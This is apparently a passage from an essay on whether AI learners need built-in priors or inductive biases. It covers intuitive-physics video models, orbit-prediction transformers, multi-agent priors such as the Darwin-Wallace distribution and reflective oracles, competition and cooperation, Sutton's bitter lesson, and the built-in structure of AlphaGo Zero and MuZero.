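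*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested V-JEPA, a network trained without outlines on ordinary videos with parts hidden. V-JEPA predicts its own learned summary of a hidden part rather than the missing pixels, so it can ignore unpredictable details. When it was given a possible and an impossible video, its prediction error was higher for the impossible one in 98% of pairs on one test, and in 66% and 62% on two others. Untrained copies of the network scored close to the 50% expected by chance, as did a network that predicted pixels and two models of the time that answered in words, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

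V-JEPA still scored over 70% after training repeatedly on only 128 hours of instructional videos. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a machine can understand intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge.

Their evidence is good for the persistence of hidden objects. On the test with the highest scores, a smaller V-JEPA got 86% of such pairs right, compared with 51% for untrained networks. For solidity and collisions, however, training did not significantly improve scores. For each concept, the researchers also used whichever video length gave each model its best score. They suggest that to understand how objects interact, a learner may need to handle them itself. An opinion paper, *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), also questions whether watching is enough.

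The two experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether a network needs object codes, possibly because their networks without such codes were trained to do different things. Those in Piloto and colleagues' experiment had to compress each frame into a code from which they could redraw it, whereas V-JEPA could discard whatever didn't help its predictions. Object codes may therefore be just one way to get a useful description of a scene. V-JEPA's designers still built in an inductive bias by having it predict summaries instead of pixels, but this bias is much more general than a list of objects.

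### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Good predictions don't guarantee that a network has learned the physical law behind them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.)

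They then trained it further on a few examples of a new task, giving the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The rule a network settles on after so few examples reveals its inductive bias. If the transformer had learned Newton's mechanics from the orbits, it should have learned the new task easily.

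The model predicted forces poorly. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described its predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass and did not include distance. When they used a simple model that received the true positions, velocities and masses, they found the correct law every time.

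This test may be slightly unfair, because a planet's own mass affects the force on it but hardly affects its orbit, so the transformer could not have learned that mass from the planet's motion. But this does not explain why the transformer got the effect of distance wrong.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always proposed legal ones, but when asked to reconstruct the board, they often produced a wrong position with exactly the same legal moves as the correct one. They had learned little about the board beyond what their training task required.

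As Vafa and colleagues point out, an earlier network recovered the law of gravity from orbits, but its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for weaker assumptions that would be enough.

They first examined how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a code that started out random. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are next to each other in space, but at the start of training their codes were no more alike than those of bins 3,500 and 12. Even after training, the best linear prediction of position from the codes had an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clumps. A network that can't measure distance accurately is very unlikely to find a law that depends on distance.

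For a related reason, Hibbard wanted ordinary arithmetic in the language that describes an agent's environments. Numbers can be similar in more ways than arbitrary symbols can, so an agent can learn from cases that are similar but not identical to the present one.

Liu and colleagues therefore gave their network the coordinates as plain numbers. Small errors then built up with each step until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle imperfect ones. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than a network with bins at every dataset size they tried.

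It still did not represent the force precisely, so they changed how many past positions it could see. With a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the acceleration a(t) bends it. Newton's law gives the acceleration from the planet's present position, so the last two positions are enough. The researchers then tried to read physical quantities from the activity inside the networks:

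| | Network sees the last 2 positions | Network sees up to 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² for the gravitational force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| R² for the shape and direction of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Error in predicting the orbit | Higher | Lower |

The network given a longer stretch of the past fitted an ellipse to it and extended the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done, while the network given a shorter stretch computed the force, as Newton did.

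Liu and colleagues call their assumptions minimal, and they are weaker than building in the law of gravity, but the researchers chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. Their task was also easier than the original, since every planet orbited a sun of the same mass. The assumption that produced Newton's force made the predictions worse, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

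The argument for accepting this drawback is that a force law should carry over to new situations. If a second star came close, the planets would leave their ellipses, but the same law would still describe each star's pull on them. Liu and colleagues expect this advantage but call it speculation, and they did not test it.

### Relativity from a falling apple

These researchers gave their networks hints because the networks used data inefficiently. Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* is about how little data an ideal reasoner might need without hints.

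In the story, stars begin to flicker in a code above an Earth where the average person is extremely clever. They stop after about a month and a half, having sent 4,194,304 bits. The message is a grid of 512 by 256 cells, and after years of work, one of people's two best theories is that it shows objects in a five-dimensional space. A second grid arrives ten years later and fits that theory. From the third, people work out how the objects accelerate. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory.

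Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to how much a learner can infer from data, since one bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. A theory with a prior weight of 2^-1,000 therefore needs about 1,000 bits of evidence to become a serious candidate. But an uncompressed 640-by-480-pixel webcam picture contains more than seven million bits. Many are redundant, but a shortage of data is not an obvious obstacle.

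The harder problem is whether the bits help to distinguish between theories of gravity. The third frame makes it possible to calculate an acceleration, but at the Earth's surface, relativity changes Newton's prediction by only about one part in a billion. Over a fall of one metre, that is less than a millionth of a millimetre, far too small for a webcam to show. The weakening of gravity with height, which Newton's law predicts, is almost as hard to detect, at about three parts in ten million over that metre. Relativity, Newton's law and "things fall with constant acceleration" therefore predict the same pictures, so by Bayes' rule, the pictures don't change the prior odds between them.

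The blogger titotal discussed the apple claim in 2023, and some participants in the discussion that followed debated which theory such a prior would favour. One thought that quantum theory practically requires weak gravity to look like relativity, if a particle of the right kind carries the force. Another replied that Newton's formula needs far fewer symbols than Einstein's, and that anyone simulating an apple in a room would use a constant force instead of either formula.

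The second participant seems right about the apple on its own. Yudkowsky can answer that he claimed only that relativity would be under consideration, and that other things in the picture, such as the bend in a blade of grass, also carry information. But the Solomonoff prior gives some weight to every computable theory, so being under consideration means little unless the theory ranks near the top. Relativity takes many more bits to write down than constant acceleration, so its prior weight is much lower, and the apple's fall doesn't narrow the gap.

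An ideal reasoner also has unlimited time to try out theories. Someone in an earlier discussion suggested testing Schmidhuber's program OOPS on three frames of a moving ball. OOPS needed so much help with the Towers of Hanoi that it probably would have inferred little from the frames.

Another reply questioned whether anyone should want to start from such a prior. A reasoner that assumes only that simple programs are more likely has to rule out a great many possible universes before it identifies this one. On this view, people want intelligence with a strong prior favoring the way this universe works, rather than truly general intelligence.

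That is a good argument for a machine that will only ever work here, and the four-bit example shows how much such a bias can save. The objections in the debate were mostly practical. A designer has to express the knowledge in a form that the learner can revise, and the learner has to know where it applies. One participant asked what a machine with a strong prior in favour of the equations for a swinging pendulum would make of people, who don't seem to follow them. The reply was that designers shouldn't overdo their priors, but that human psychology has statistical laws too. A person who falls off a ladder accelerates just like a falling apple, but the law of gravity is little help in predicting whether someone will climb the ladder.

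## What changes when competition for resources is built into an agent?

Other agents differ from everything else in an agent's environment, such as a falling apple, because they can work out what the agent is about to do and change their plans in response. A designer might therefore want an agent to expect rivals from the start, just as engineers build in symmetries and the conservation of energy.

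### A forager and its rival

Suppose food grows in two patches. Each morning a forager and a stronger rival choose a patch without seeing each other's choice, and the forager eats only if they choose different patches. If the forager follows a deterministic rule, such as "left on odd days", a rival that can run the same rule will choose the forager's patch every day, and the forager will starve. A more complicated rule helps only if the rival can't compute it in time.

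If the forager tosses a fair coin instead, it eats on half the days on average, even if the rival knows about the coin. No other method guarantees as much. A forager that goes left with probability p can count on eating only with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller, because the rival can always pick the likelier patch. Choosing at random is therefore the safest strategy here, although it looked like a poor one in the button game, where the agent learned nothing by it.

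Now suppose the forager doesn't know about rivals and thinks that a flood empties one of the patches each day. Each of its hypotheses gives some fixed chance that the flood hits the left patch, whatever the forager does. The forager therefore goes to the patch that has flooded less often so far, or goes left if the counts are equal. The rival can run this rule too.

| Day | "Floods" so far (left, right) | Forager goes | Rival goes | Does the forager eat? |
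|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | left | left | no |
| 2 | 1, 0 | right | right | no |
| 3 | 1, 1 | left | left | no |
| 4 | 2, 1 | right | right | no |

After 100 days, the forager has counted 50 floods in each patch. It concludes that each patch floods half the time and expects to eat every other day, but it has not eaten once. Its counts are correct, but it can never find the cause of its hunger because none of its hypotheses makes the flood depend on where the forager goes. A better learner would notice that the floods alternate and would switch patches, but a rival that could run the improved rule would switch as well.

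The rival acts like Hilary Putnam's program, which generated a sequence designed to defeat a given predictor. The rival has a reason to produce such a sequence because it gains from the forager's mistakes, whereas one could reply to Putnam that there is no reason to expect one in nature.

In *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) describe a similar puzzle, the "elusive-model paradox". A predator tries to predict where its prey will be, while the prey tries to predict the predator. Whichever is better at inference has the advantage. If both can infer any computable rule, they run into the halting problem, and some of their decisions would take forever.

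### Weighting worlds by who lives in them

The Solomonoff prior covers every computable environment, including those with rivals. But Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue that under most reference machines, environments with other agents have a total weight of almost zero. They compare using such a prior to designing intelligent agents for Mars. Adding realistic physics wouldn't fix this, because an environment can have realistic physics and no other agents, as Mars does. They also cite a 2007 comparison in which young children and chimpanzees had similar abilities with space, quantities and causes, but the children were better at dealing with others.

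Their alternative is the **Darwin-Wallace distribution**, named after the two discoverers of natural selection. It gives more weight to worlds whose inhabitants have survived in each other's company:

1. Draw a base environment μ with room for m agents, with probability 2^(−K(μ)). Its rules treat all the agents alike, and the agents all have the same possible actions and observations, so they differ only in behaviour.
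2. Draw each agent π separately, with probability 2^(−K(π)). The starting weight of a whole world is the product of these probabilities.
3. Let the agents act. After each step, an agent dies with probability δ × (1 − R)/2 + ε, where R is its average reward so far, between −1 and 1, and δ and ε are small constants.
4. Replace the dead agents with new ones.
5. With probability c, replace the base environment with a newly drawn one but keep the agents.

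After i steps, each kind of agent has a probability q(π) of being in the population. The weight of a world is then 2^(−K(μ)) × q(π₁) × … × q(πₘ).

If δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, an agent with the maximum average reward of 1 has a 1% chance of dying at each step, and an agent that averages −1 has an 11% chance. If these averages stay constant, the first agent has an 82% chance of surviving 20 steps and the second about 10%. The constant c keeps an agent from prospering merely because it suits one environment. When its environment or the agents around it change, it must adapt to keep earning reward.

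How strongly this process favours capable agents depends on where the replacements come from, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues allow two options. If replacements always come from the original program-length distribution, each kind of agent ends up with a share proportional to its starting weight times its average lifetime. With the constants above, lifetimes range from about 9 steps to 100, so selection can raise one agent's weight relative to another's by a factor of at most 11. That offsets fewer than four bits of program length, but a sophisticated agent may need thousands.

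If newcomers instead come from the current population, the advantage compounds. When nearly all the agents are of the worst kind, the share of the best kind grows by about 10% per step, which would make up for 1,000 extra bits in about 7,300 steps. But this works only in the idealised calculation, because in a real population of a million agents, one with a starting weight of 2^-1,000 would almost certainly never have appeared.

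Hernández-Orallo and colleagues themselves write that the distribution "has so many options and is uncomputable in so many ways" that people need a more practical alternative. Every choice of m, i, c, the death rule and the reference machines gives a different definition of intelligence. They also say that a single reference machine might produce roughly the same weights directly, but finding it would be as hard as defining the distribution.

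Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose a practical alternative, a series of tests at rising levels. A tester puts a first generation of agents of unknown ability into a set of shared environments, measures their average rewards, removes most of the weaker ones and adds new ones. Agents that do well at one level become part of the test at the next. Unlike the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, this method needs no human language and could continue beyond human ability. The researchers admit that a very intelligent agent might do badly among simple ones, and they suggest testing it again at a higher level.

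When agents compete, there may be no clear best one. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses paper beats one who always chooses rock and loses to one who always chooses scissors. An agent's score can therefore depend on which other agents are in the test, even if the tester averages over many environments.

### Ideas that are easy to pass on

The Darwin-Wallace distribution doesn't require its agents to be enemies, because the base environment determines whether they can share rewards. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues expect competition if eating a reward uses it up, and they expect agents to have a reason to cooperate if a group can share a reward without limit.

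Goertzel's **embodied communication prior** is based on a more cooperative setting. It measures the simplicity of a goal or environment by how easily members of a community of agents with bodies could communicate it to each other. For example, tying a knot is simple under this prior because a sailor can show somebody how to do it in a minute, but complex under a prior based on program length because a program that simulates the rope would be long. With some further assumptions about what agents communicate, Goertzel derives a mind with separate but interacting systems for skills, facts, experiences, attention and intentions.

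Either set of weights could serve as ν in Goertzel's definition of pragmatic general intelligence, which *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) presents as a way to admit priors other than Solomonoff's. But they would favour different abilities. The Darwin-Wallace weights depend on which minds an agent is likely to meet, while Goertzel's depend on which ideas others could easily teach it, and the forager's rival has nothing to gain from teaching the forager.

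### A grain of truth

To learn about its rival from experience, the forager has to start by assigning some probability to what the rival actually does. Game theorists call this condition a **grain of truth**. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a result about players who repeat the same game forever, each playing the best response to its own beliefs. If all the players have a grain of truth, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain by changing strategy alone. In the forager's game, this means that both players choose at random if they care almost entirely about today's meal.

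The condition is hard to meet. Suppose the forager has a list of strategies that the rival might follow, and the rival has a similar list for the forager. The forager's best response must be on the rival's list. If it is missing, adding it changes the rival's beliefs and so the rival's best response, which may now be missing from the forager's list. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes this loop and concludes that the lists must contain the best responses to themselves from the start. Listing every computable strategy isn't enough, because the best response to a mixture of them all is not, in general, computable.

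A short list of strategies can work in a particular game. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. Kalai and Lehrer's list contains strategies of the form "cooperate until round t, then defect, but if anyone defects earlier, defect forever after". *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains that the best response to any beliefs about this list is also on it. But the list is useful only for this game.

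The general solution uses a **reflective oracle**, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what a program will probably do, even if that program consults the same device. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes the difficulties it must overcome. Two programs that try to predict each other by simulation will never finish, because each must simulate the other's simulation. And no ordinary procedure can predict every program, since a program could ask for the prediction about itself and do the opposite.

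The oracle avoids this by sometimes answering at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely to print "left" than "right", then prints "right" if the answer is yes and "left" if it is no. A definite answer would always be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints "left" with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle's rules allow a random answer to a question exactly on the boundary.

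The same thing happens if the forager and its rival both consult the oracle about today's choice. If the oracle implied that the forager would go left with probability 0.6, the rival would always go left. The forager would learn this from the oracle and always go right, which contradicts the 0.6. The oracle's answers are consistent only if each goes left with probability 1/2.

Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein used this device in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). They considered all the strategies that a program can follow with the oracle's help. This class includes every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that an agent with such beliefs therefore has a grain of truth even when it faces other agents as powerful as itself.

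Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, say the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, because its players explored by Thompson sampling instead of always playing their best response. Their new proof covers players who never deliberately explore, as long as they know the game and repeat it forever. In unknown games, players use Thompson sampling, and the probability that each is playing a nearly best response approaches 1, even if they don't know at the start that the others exist.

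In principle, an agent can therefore learn to handle rivals without a built-in idea of a rival, provided that its hypotheses include processes that can predict the agent itself. This partly answers *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), which argues that nobody can infer other agents' responses in advance without some prior knowledge of their goals. That may be true, but the players in these theorems learn from behaviour as they go and don't assume that the others choose sensibly. The theorems don't establish how long learning takes, and an agent using Thompson sampling can still fall into a trap while it learns.

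Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised an objection to results of this kind in 2001, when they proved that convergence can fail if each reward changes by a tiny random amount. A forager that finds the berries on the left slightly tastier almost never values the two patches equally, so it has no reason to randomise, and a rival can exploit it. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their framework excludes such arbitrary changes and that the oracle can make the values of two actions exactly equal. The reply is mathematically sound, but it makes the result look delicate, since a real animal would nearly always have some slight preference.

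A program can approximate the answers of some reflective oracles through successive guesses, though nobody can tell how close the current guess is. Wyeth and colleagues are more worried about the assumption that all players share the same oracle, which they find hard to justify. They suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Without such common ground, they see no convincing reason for a player to begin with an equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium strategy is to randomise, but a player whose opponent usually chooses rock should choose paper.

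### Rivals met in training

An agent can also learn to expect rivals by training against them. Its designers then don't have to write rivals into a prior, but the agent has to learn from opponents that are also changing. Suppose the forager and the rival both behave like the Stayer in the button game, repeating a choice after a success and switching after a failure. If both start on the left, the forager goes left, right, right, left, while the rival goes left, left, right, right, and then both repeat the cycle. The forager eats every other day. Neither animal settles, because each keeps adjusting to the previous day's result. A third animal that noticed the cycle could go to the same patch as the forager every morning.

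In the best-known experiment on this kind of training, run seven years ago, OpenAI researchers had simulated players compete at hide-and-seek in spaces with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned rewards when all of them were out of sight, and the seekers when they could see at least one hider. Moving objects earned nothing by itself. Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. The hiders then began locking the ramps in place before the seekers could use them. Later the seekers discovered that they could climb on a box and ride it to the shelter, which surprised the researchers.

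Each new strategy gave the other team a new problem, so the researchers didn't have to write a series of harder and harder lessons. The players also learned three of five further tasks, such as building to a plan, faster than players starting from scratch. This is moderate evidence that competition can teach skills that are useful in other tasks. But the researchers had supplied the boxes, ramps, physics and ability to lock things, and most of what the players learned was about these objects.

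*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a more recent Google-led paper, states that the most impressive results come from games of pure competition or tasks of pure cooperation. Learning in situations that mix the two, such as negotiations over trade or the climate, "remains an unsolved challenge". The paper attributes this to the standard method, which trains agents to do more of whatever worked in the past and so assumes that the environment stays the same. Some newer methods account for how an agent's actions will affect what others learn, but they often assume that the others don't do the same.

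A prior and a training history can produce the same behaviour, but their gaps are found in different ways. A designer can read the weights in an explicit prior and see that it leaves out, say, opponents who bluff. A trained network's expectations depend on the opponents it faced in training, so a tester may not discover a gap until a new opponent exploits it.

### Does competition favour specialists?

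Goldfeder and colleagues argue against building general systems on the grounds that competition for limited resources may favor narrow agents. They cite ecologists who hold that a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any of them. They apply the same reasoning to companies, which disappear if they perform too poorly, and to AI models, which will be abandoned if they cost too much or make too many mistakes in the areas users care about.

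The argument depends on how long the environment stays the same. Suppose one kind of plant multiplies its numbers by 1.5 in wet years and by 0.5 in dry ones, while a hardier plant exactly maintains its numbers in both:

| | Specialist's numbers after 10 years | Generalist's numbers after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every year wet | 58 times the original | unchanged |
| Wet and dry years alternate | 0.24 times the original | unchanged |

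When wet and dry years are equally common, both plants have the same average multiplier, 1.0. The specialist still dies out, because a wet year followed by a dry one cuts its population by 25%. Competition for the same ground would therefore favour the specialist in a steady climate and the generalist in a variable one. The constant c in the Darwin-Wallace distribution has a similar purpose, so a world with a high c should select for adaptability even though its agents compete.

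Rivals that learn also make specialisation risky. A forager that specialises in the left patch will starve as soon as the rival notices, even if the forager knows that patch better than anyone.

Goldfeder and colleagues can answer that AI systems differ from plants because a company can build a new specialist or call on a different one when conditions change. They recommend combining specialists into larger systems and note that some successful models already send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters. This is a fair point about how to build a system, but it doesn't show that the whole system must be narrow. Something still has to recognise which specialist a new problem needs, or that none of them is suitable.

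Their own goal, a system that can learn to beat people at any task people can do, also requires considerable generality. They measure it by how quickly an agent acquires new skills, which a pure specialist doesn't need to do. They call their conclusion narrow and say it doesn't make generality bad. The argument supports using experts in stable fields, but it doesn't show that competition would eliminate whatever can produce new experts.

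### What an agent that expects rivals may never learn

Expecting rivals can protect an agent from exploitation, but it can also make the agent miss the benefits of cooperation. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma with the rewards above lasts ten rounds, and the agent considers two hypotheses about the other player: it always defects, or it cooperates until somebody defects and then defects in every later round.

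| Agent's opening move | Total against a constant defector | Total against a conditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Cooperate | 1.8 | 6.4 |

These totals assume that the agent plays as well as possible after its first move. Against the conditional cooperator, for example, it cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last, when the other player can no longer respond. Opening with cooperation risks 0.2 and may gain 3.6, so it is worthwhile if the chance of meeting a conditional cooperator exceeds 1 in 19. An agent with an ordinary suspicion of strangers would therefore still open with cooperation.

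But an agent that puts this chance at 2% will defect. It then sees the other player cooperate in the first round and realises its mistake, but the cooperation is over for good. If the other player moves second in each round, the agent doesn't even learn that it was wrong. That player answers the defection with its own, exactly as a constant defector would, so the agent stays 98% sure that it has met a constant defector. Like AIXI under a dogmatic prior, it never takes the action that would test its belief.

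This calculation shows a possible outcome but doesn't tell us how often it occurs. The psychologists Michael Tomasello and Esther Herrmann, whom Hernández-Orallo and colleagues quote, offer some indirect evidence. They think people differ from other apes because they evolved skills and motives for complex cooperation as well as social skills for competing. If they are right, a designer who built in only the competitive skills would leave out much of what makes people good at dealing with each other.

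An agent can also miss chances to cooperate if its prior treats the other player as entirely separate. In the "twin" prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. Under classical game theory, the agent should defect, because defecting brings a higher reward whatever the copy does. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about the copy's, because "similar agents behave similarly in similar situations". It then expects a reward of 0.6 if it cooperates and only 0.2 if it defects.

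The copy doesn't have to be exact. Suppose the agent believes there is a probability s that the other player will make the same choice it does. Cooperating is worth 0.6s and defecting is worth 0.2s + (1 − s), so the agent cooperates if s is above about 71%. Many philosophers reject this reasoning because the agent's choice doesn't cause the other player's.

The same paper argues that a preference for short programs makes such similarities likely. A world with two similar agents takes less code to describe than a world with two unrelated ones, since much of the code can serve for both. This is compatible with the complaint that most reference machines give almost no weight to worlds with other agents. Under such a prior, an agent has little reason to expect other agents, but if it meets one, it has some reason to expect that agent to resemble itself. This expectation can also be wrong, and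 an agent that mistakes a determined rival for one like itself will cooperate and get nothing.

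## Should designers supply priors, or should systems learn them?

A designer who builds an agent to expect rivals, or partners like itself, is guessing which other agents it will meet. The agent, or a process that produces it, could instead learn these expectations from data. AI researchers have argued about the two approaches since the field began, mostly over knowledge of space, objects and language.

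### The child machine

In 1950, Alan Turing estimated that a program able to pass for a person in conversation would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people might finish such a program in fifty years if they discarded nothing. Turing wanted a faster method, so he suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it.

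Turing compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He proposed that an experimenter build a child machine, see how well it learned, then change it and try again. He likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement replacing natural selection. He expected it to be quicker because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that might fix it. He also considered a child machine with a complete system of logic built in.

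Turing also saw a limit on learning from reward. If a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the pupil can't receive more information than roughly the number of rewards and punishments given. He therefore wanted the teacher to have another way to communicate, such as a language for giving the machine orders.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought that systems should start with substantial built-in knowledge. McCarthy (1997), in *The Well-Designed Child*, suggested that children are born ready to see the world in terms of objects that move continuously and persist when out of sight. In slides for a 2007 talk with the same title, he listed other features of the world that a robot child should be ready for, including solidity, gravity, people with purposes, and "natural kinds". Lemons are a natural kind because they share properties that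 nobody has discovered yet. A child who expects this can taste one sour lemon and predict that the next will be sour too.

McCarthy expected that a machine starting from a blank slate would take a long time to infer that three-dimensional objects exist, and he didn't think any AI system had done it. Networks have since learned from ordinary video to predict that hidden objects persist, but the same training did little to teach them that objects are solid.

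McCarthy also set a challenge based on an experiment with babies. The babies see one object go behind a screen, and shortly afterwards another comes out, as if the first had hit it. When the experimenters remove the screen, the babies look longer if the first object stops short of the second, which suggests that they had inferred a collision. He asked for a robot baby that could make this inference "honestly". It could start with knowledge of collisions and hidden objects, but it would have to combine the two itself.

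### The bitter lesson

The most influential argument against such lists comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed seventy years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build in their own understanding of a subject, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and eventually a method that relies on large amounts of search or learning overtakes theirs. In chess, for example, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game.

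Sutton attributes this to computing getting steadily cheaper. Within one research project, adding knowledge may be the only way to improve a system, but over a slightly longer period, the extra computing matters more. He wants researchers to build in only methods for discovering things, and to stop looking for "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". This would rule out almost all of McCarthy's list. In Sutton's later proposals, an agent's design contains nothing specific to its world, and the agent learns everything about that world while it runs.

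The history is good evidence against relying on detailed, hand-written expertise, but it doesn't support so broad a ban. Sutton notes that modern vision networks still use convolution and certain kinds of invariance, and convolution is a simple way to think about space. Built-in knowledge can also keep helping as computing grows. In the experiment with falling objects, an ordinary network needed about 13 times as much computing to match one with a built-in symmetry. If the price of computing halves every two years, the ordinary network would take about seven years to reach that performance on the same budget, and the network with the symmetry would benefit from the lower prices too.

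His explanation also depends on computing being the scarce resource. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself, but cheaper computing doesn't give a robot more experience of real staircases or repair the damage from a fall.

### What the Go programs were given

Go is the best test case, because researchers at Google DeepMind removed built-in knowledge from their programs in stages. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly from the games of human experts. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. They described it as starting "tabula rasa", or from a blank slate, and it beat the earlier program 100 games to none.

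AlphaGo Zero chooses its moves with a tree search, which follows possible moves and replies into the future. At each position in the tree, the search picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability that a neural network assigns to the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of times the search has tried any move from this position, and c is a constant.

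Suppose c is 1.25 and the search has made 99 tries from a position. Move A has a Q of 0.55, a P of 0.7 and 80 tries. Move B has a Q of 0.50, a P of 0.3 and 19 tries. The formula gives 0.66 for A and 0.69 for B, so the search tries B next, although A has done better so far. After many tries, the program plays the move it has tried most. It then trains the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game, which makes the next search better.

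AlphaGo Zero learned P, its prior over moves, but the programmers supplied the formula, the tree, and several facts about Go that they listed. They gave the program the rules, which it used to work out the position after each imagined move and to score finished games. Its network received the board as a 19-by-19 grid. The program also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board makes no difference to the game, which yields eight training examples from each position.

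The psychologist Gary Marcus objected to the blank-slate description. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) treats a mind as the product of innate algorithms, innate ways of representing the world, innate knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have no innate knowledge or representations and only minimal innate algorithms. AlphaGo Zero had a good deal of all three innate components. The researchers built in tree search rather than leaving the program to discover it, and they built in convolution, which lets a network recognise the same pattern of stones anywhere on the board. When they moved on to chess, where rotating the board changes the game, the researchers, rather than the program, decided to stop using board symmetry.

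Marcus also pointed to DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which was closer to a blank slate because it started without rules, symmetries or a tree search. He suspected that it would have failed at Go, and concluded that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its success to its built-in structure. This was a guess, since nobody had published the comparison. But he thought it indisputable that DeepMind's programs were unlikely to do as well if the researchers actually removed the built-in knowledge.

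Less than two years later, the researchers removed some of this built-in knowledge. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) described MuZero, which learns its own substitute for the rules. One part of its network turns the current position into a list of numbers. A second part turns this list and an imagined move into a new list and a predicted reward. A third part uses each list to predict good moves and the eventual result. The numbers don't have to describe the board, because the researchers trained the network only to predict moves, results and rewards.

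| | AlphaGo Zero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Games played by people | No | No |
| Rules for working out the position after an imagined move | Built in | Learned |
| Which imagined moves are legal | Built in | Learned, except for the move it is about to play |
| When an imagined game has ended, and who won | Built in | Learned |
| Rotations and reflections of the board | Built in | Not used |
| Tree search | Built in | Built in |
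| Convolution, with the board as a grid | Built in | Built in |

MuZero matched AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's more general successor, at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go. In Go, its learned model worked as well as the exact rules, even when the search ran a hundred times longer than in training. The same algorithm set a new record across 57 Atari games. Marcus had expected that a system for both board games and video games would need more innate machinery than a system for either alone, but MuZero had fewer built-in facts than AlphaGo Zero.

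The built-in parts that remained support Marcus, though. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the search with a standard trial-and-error method on the game Ms. Pac-Man, the program learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. They also adjusted MuZero for chess, giving it the last 100 positions instead of the last eight used for Go. It needed them to predict draws, which only someone who knew the rules of chess would have realized. During training, MuZero also relied on the real game to enforce the rules and determine the winner.

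So designers could leave out the facts about Go, but not the search or the network's inductive bias. Learning without built-in facts took a lot of experience. MuZero trained on 20 billion frames of each Atari game, or more than ten years of continuous play. A version designed to use less data trained on about 39 days' worth, but its median score was lower.

### Strong assumptions that nobody wrote down

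In a 2017 debate, Marcus proposed ten things that an AI system might need from the start, including representations of objects, causality, and an understanding of places and paths. Yann LeCun replied that none of them had to be innate. Marcus found this odd, because LeCun had argued in his early work on convolution that a network can't generalise well on real problems without some built-in knowledge of the task.

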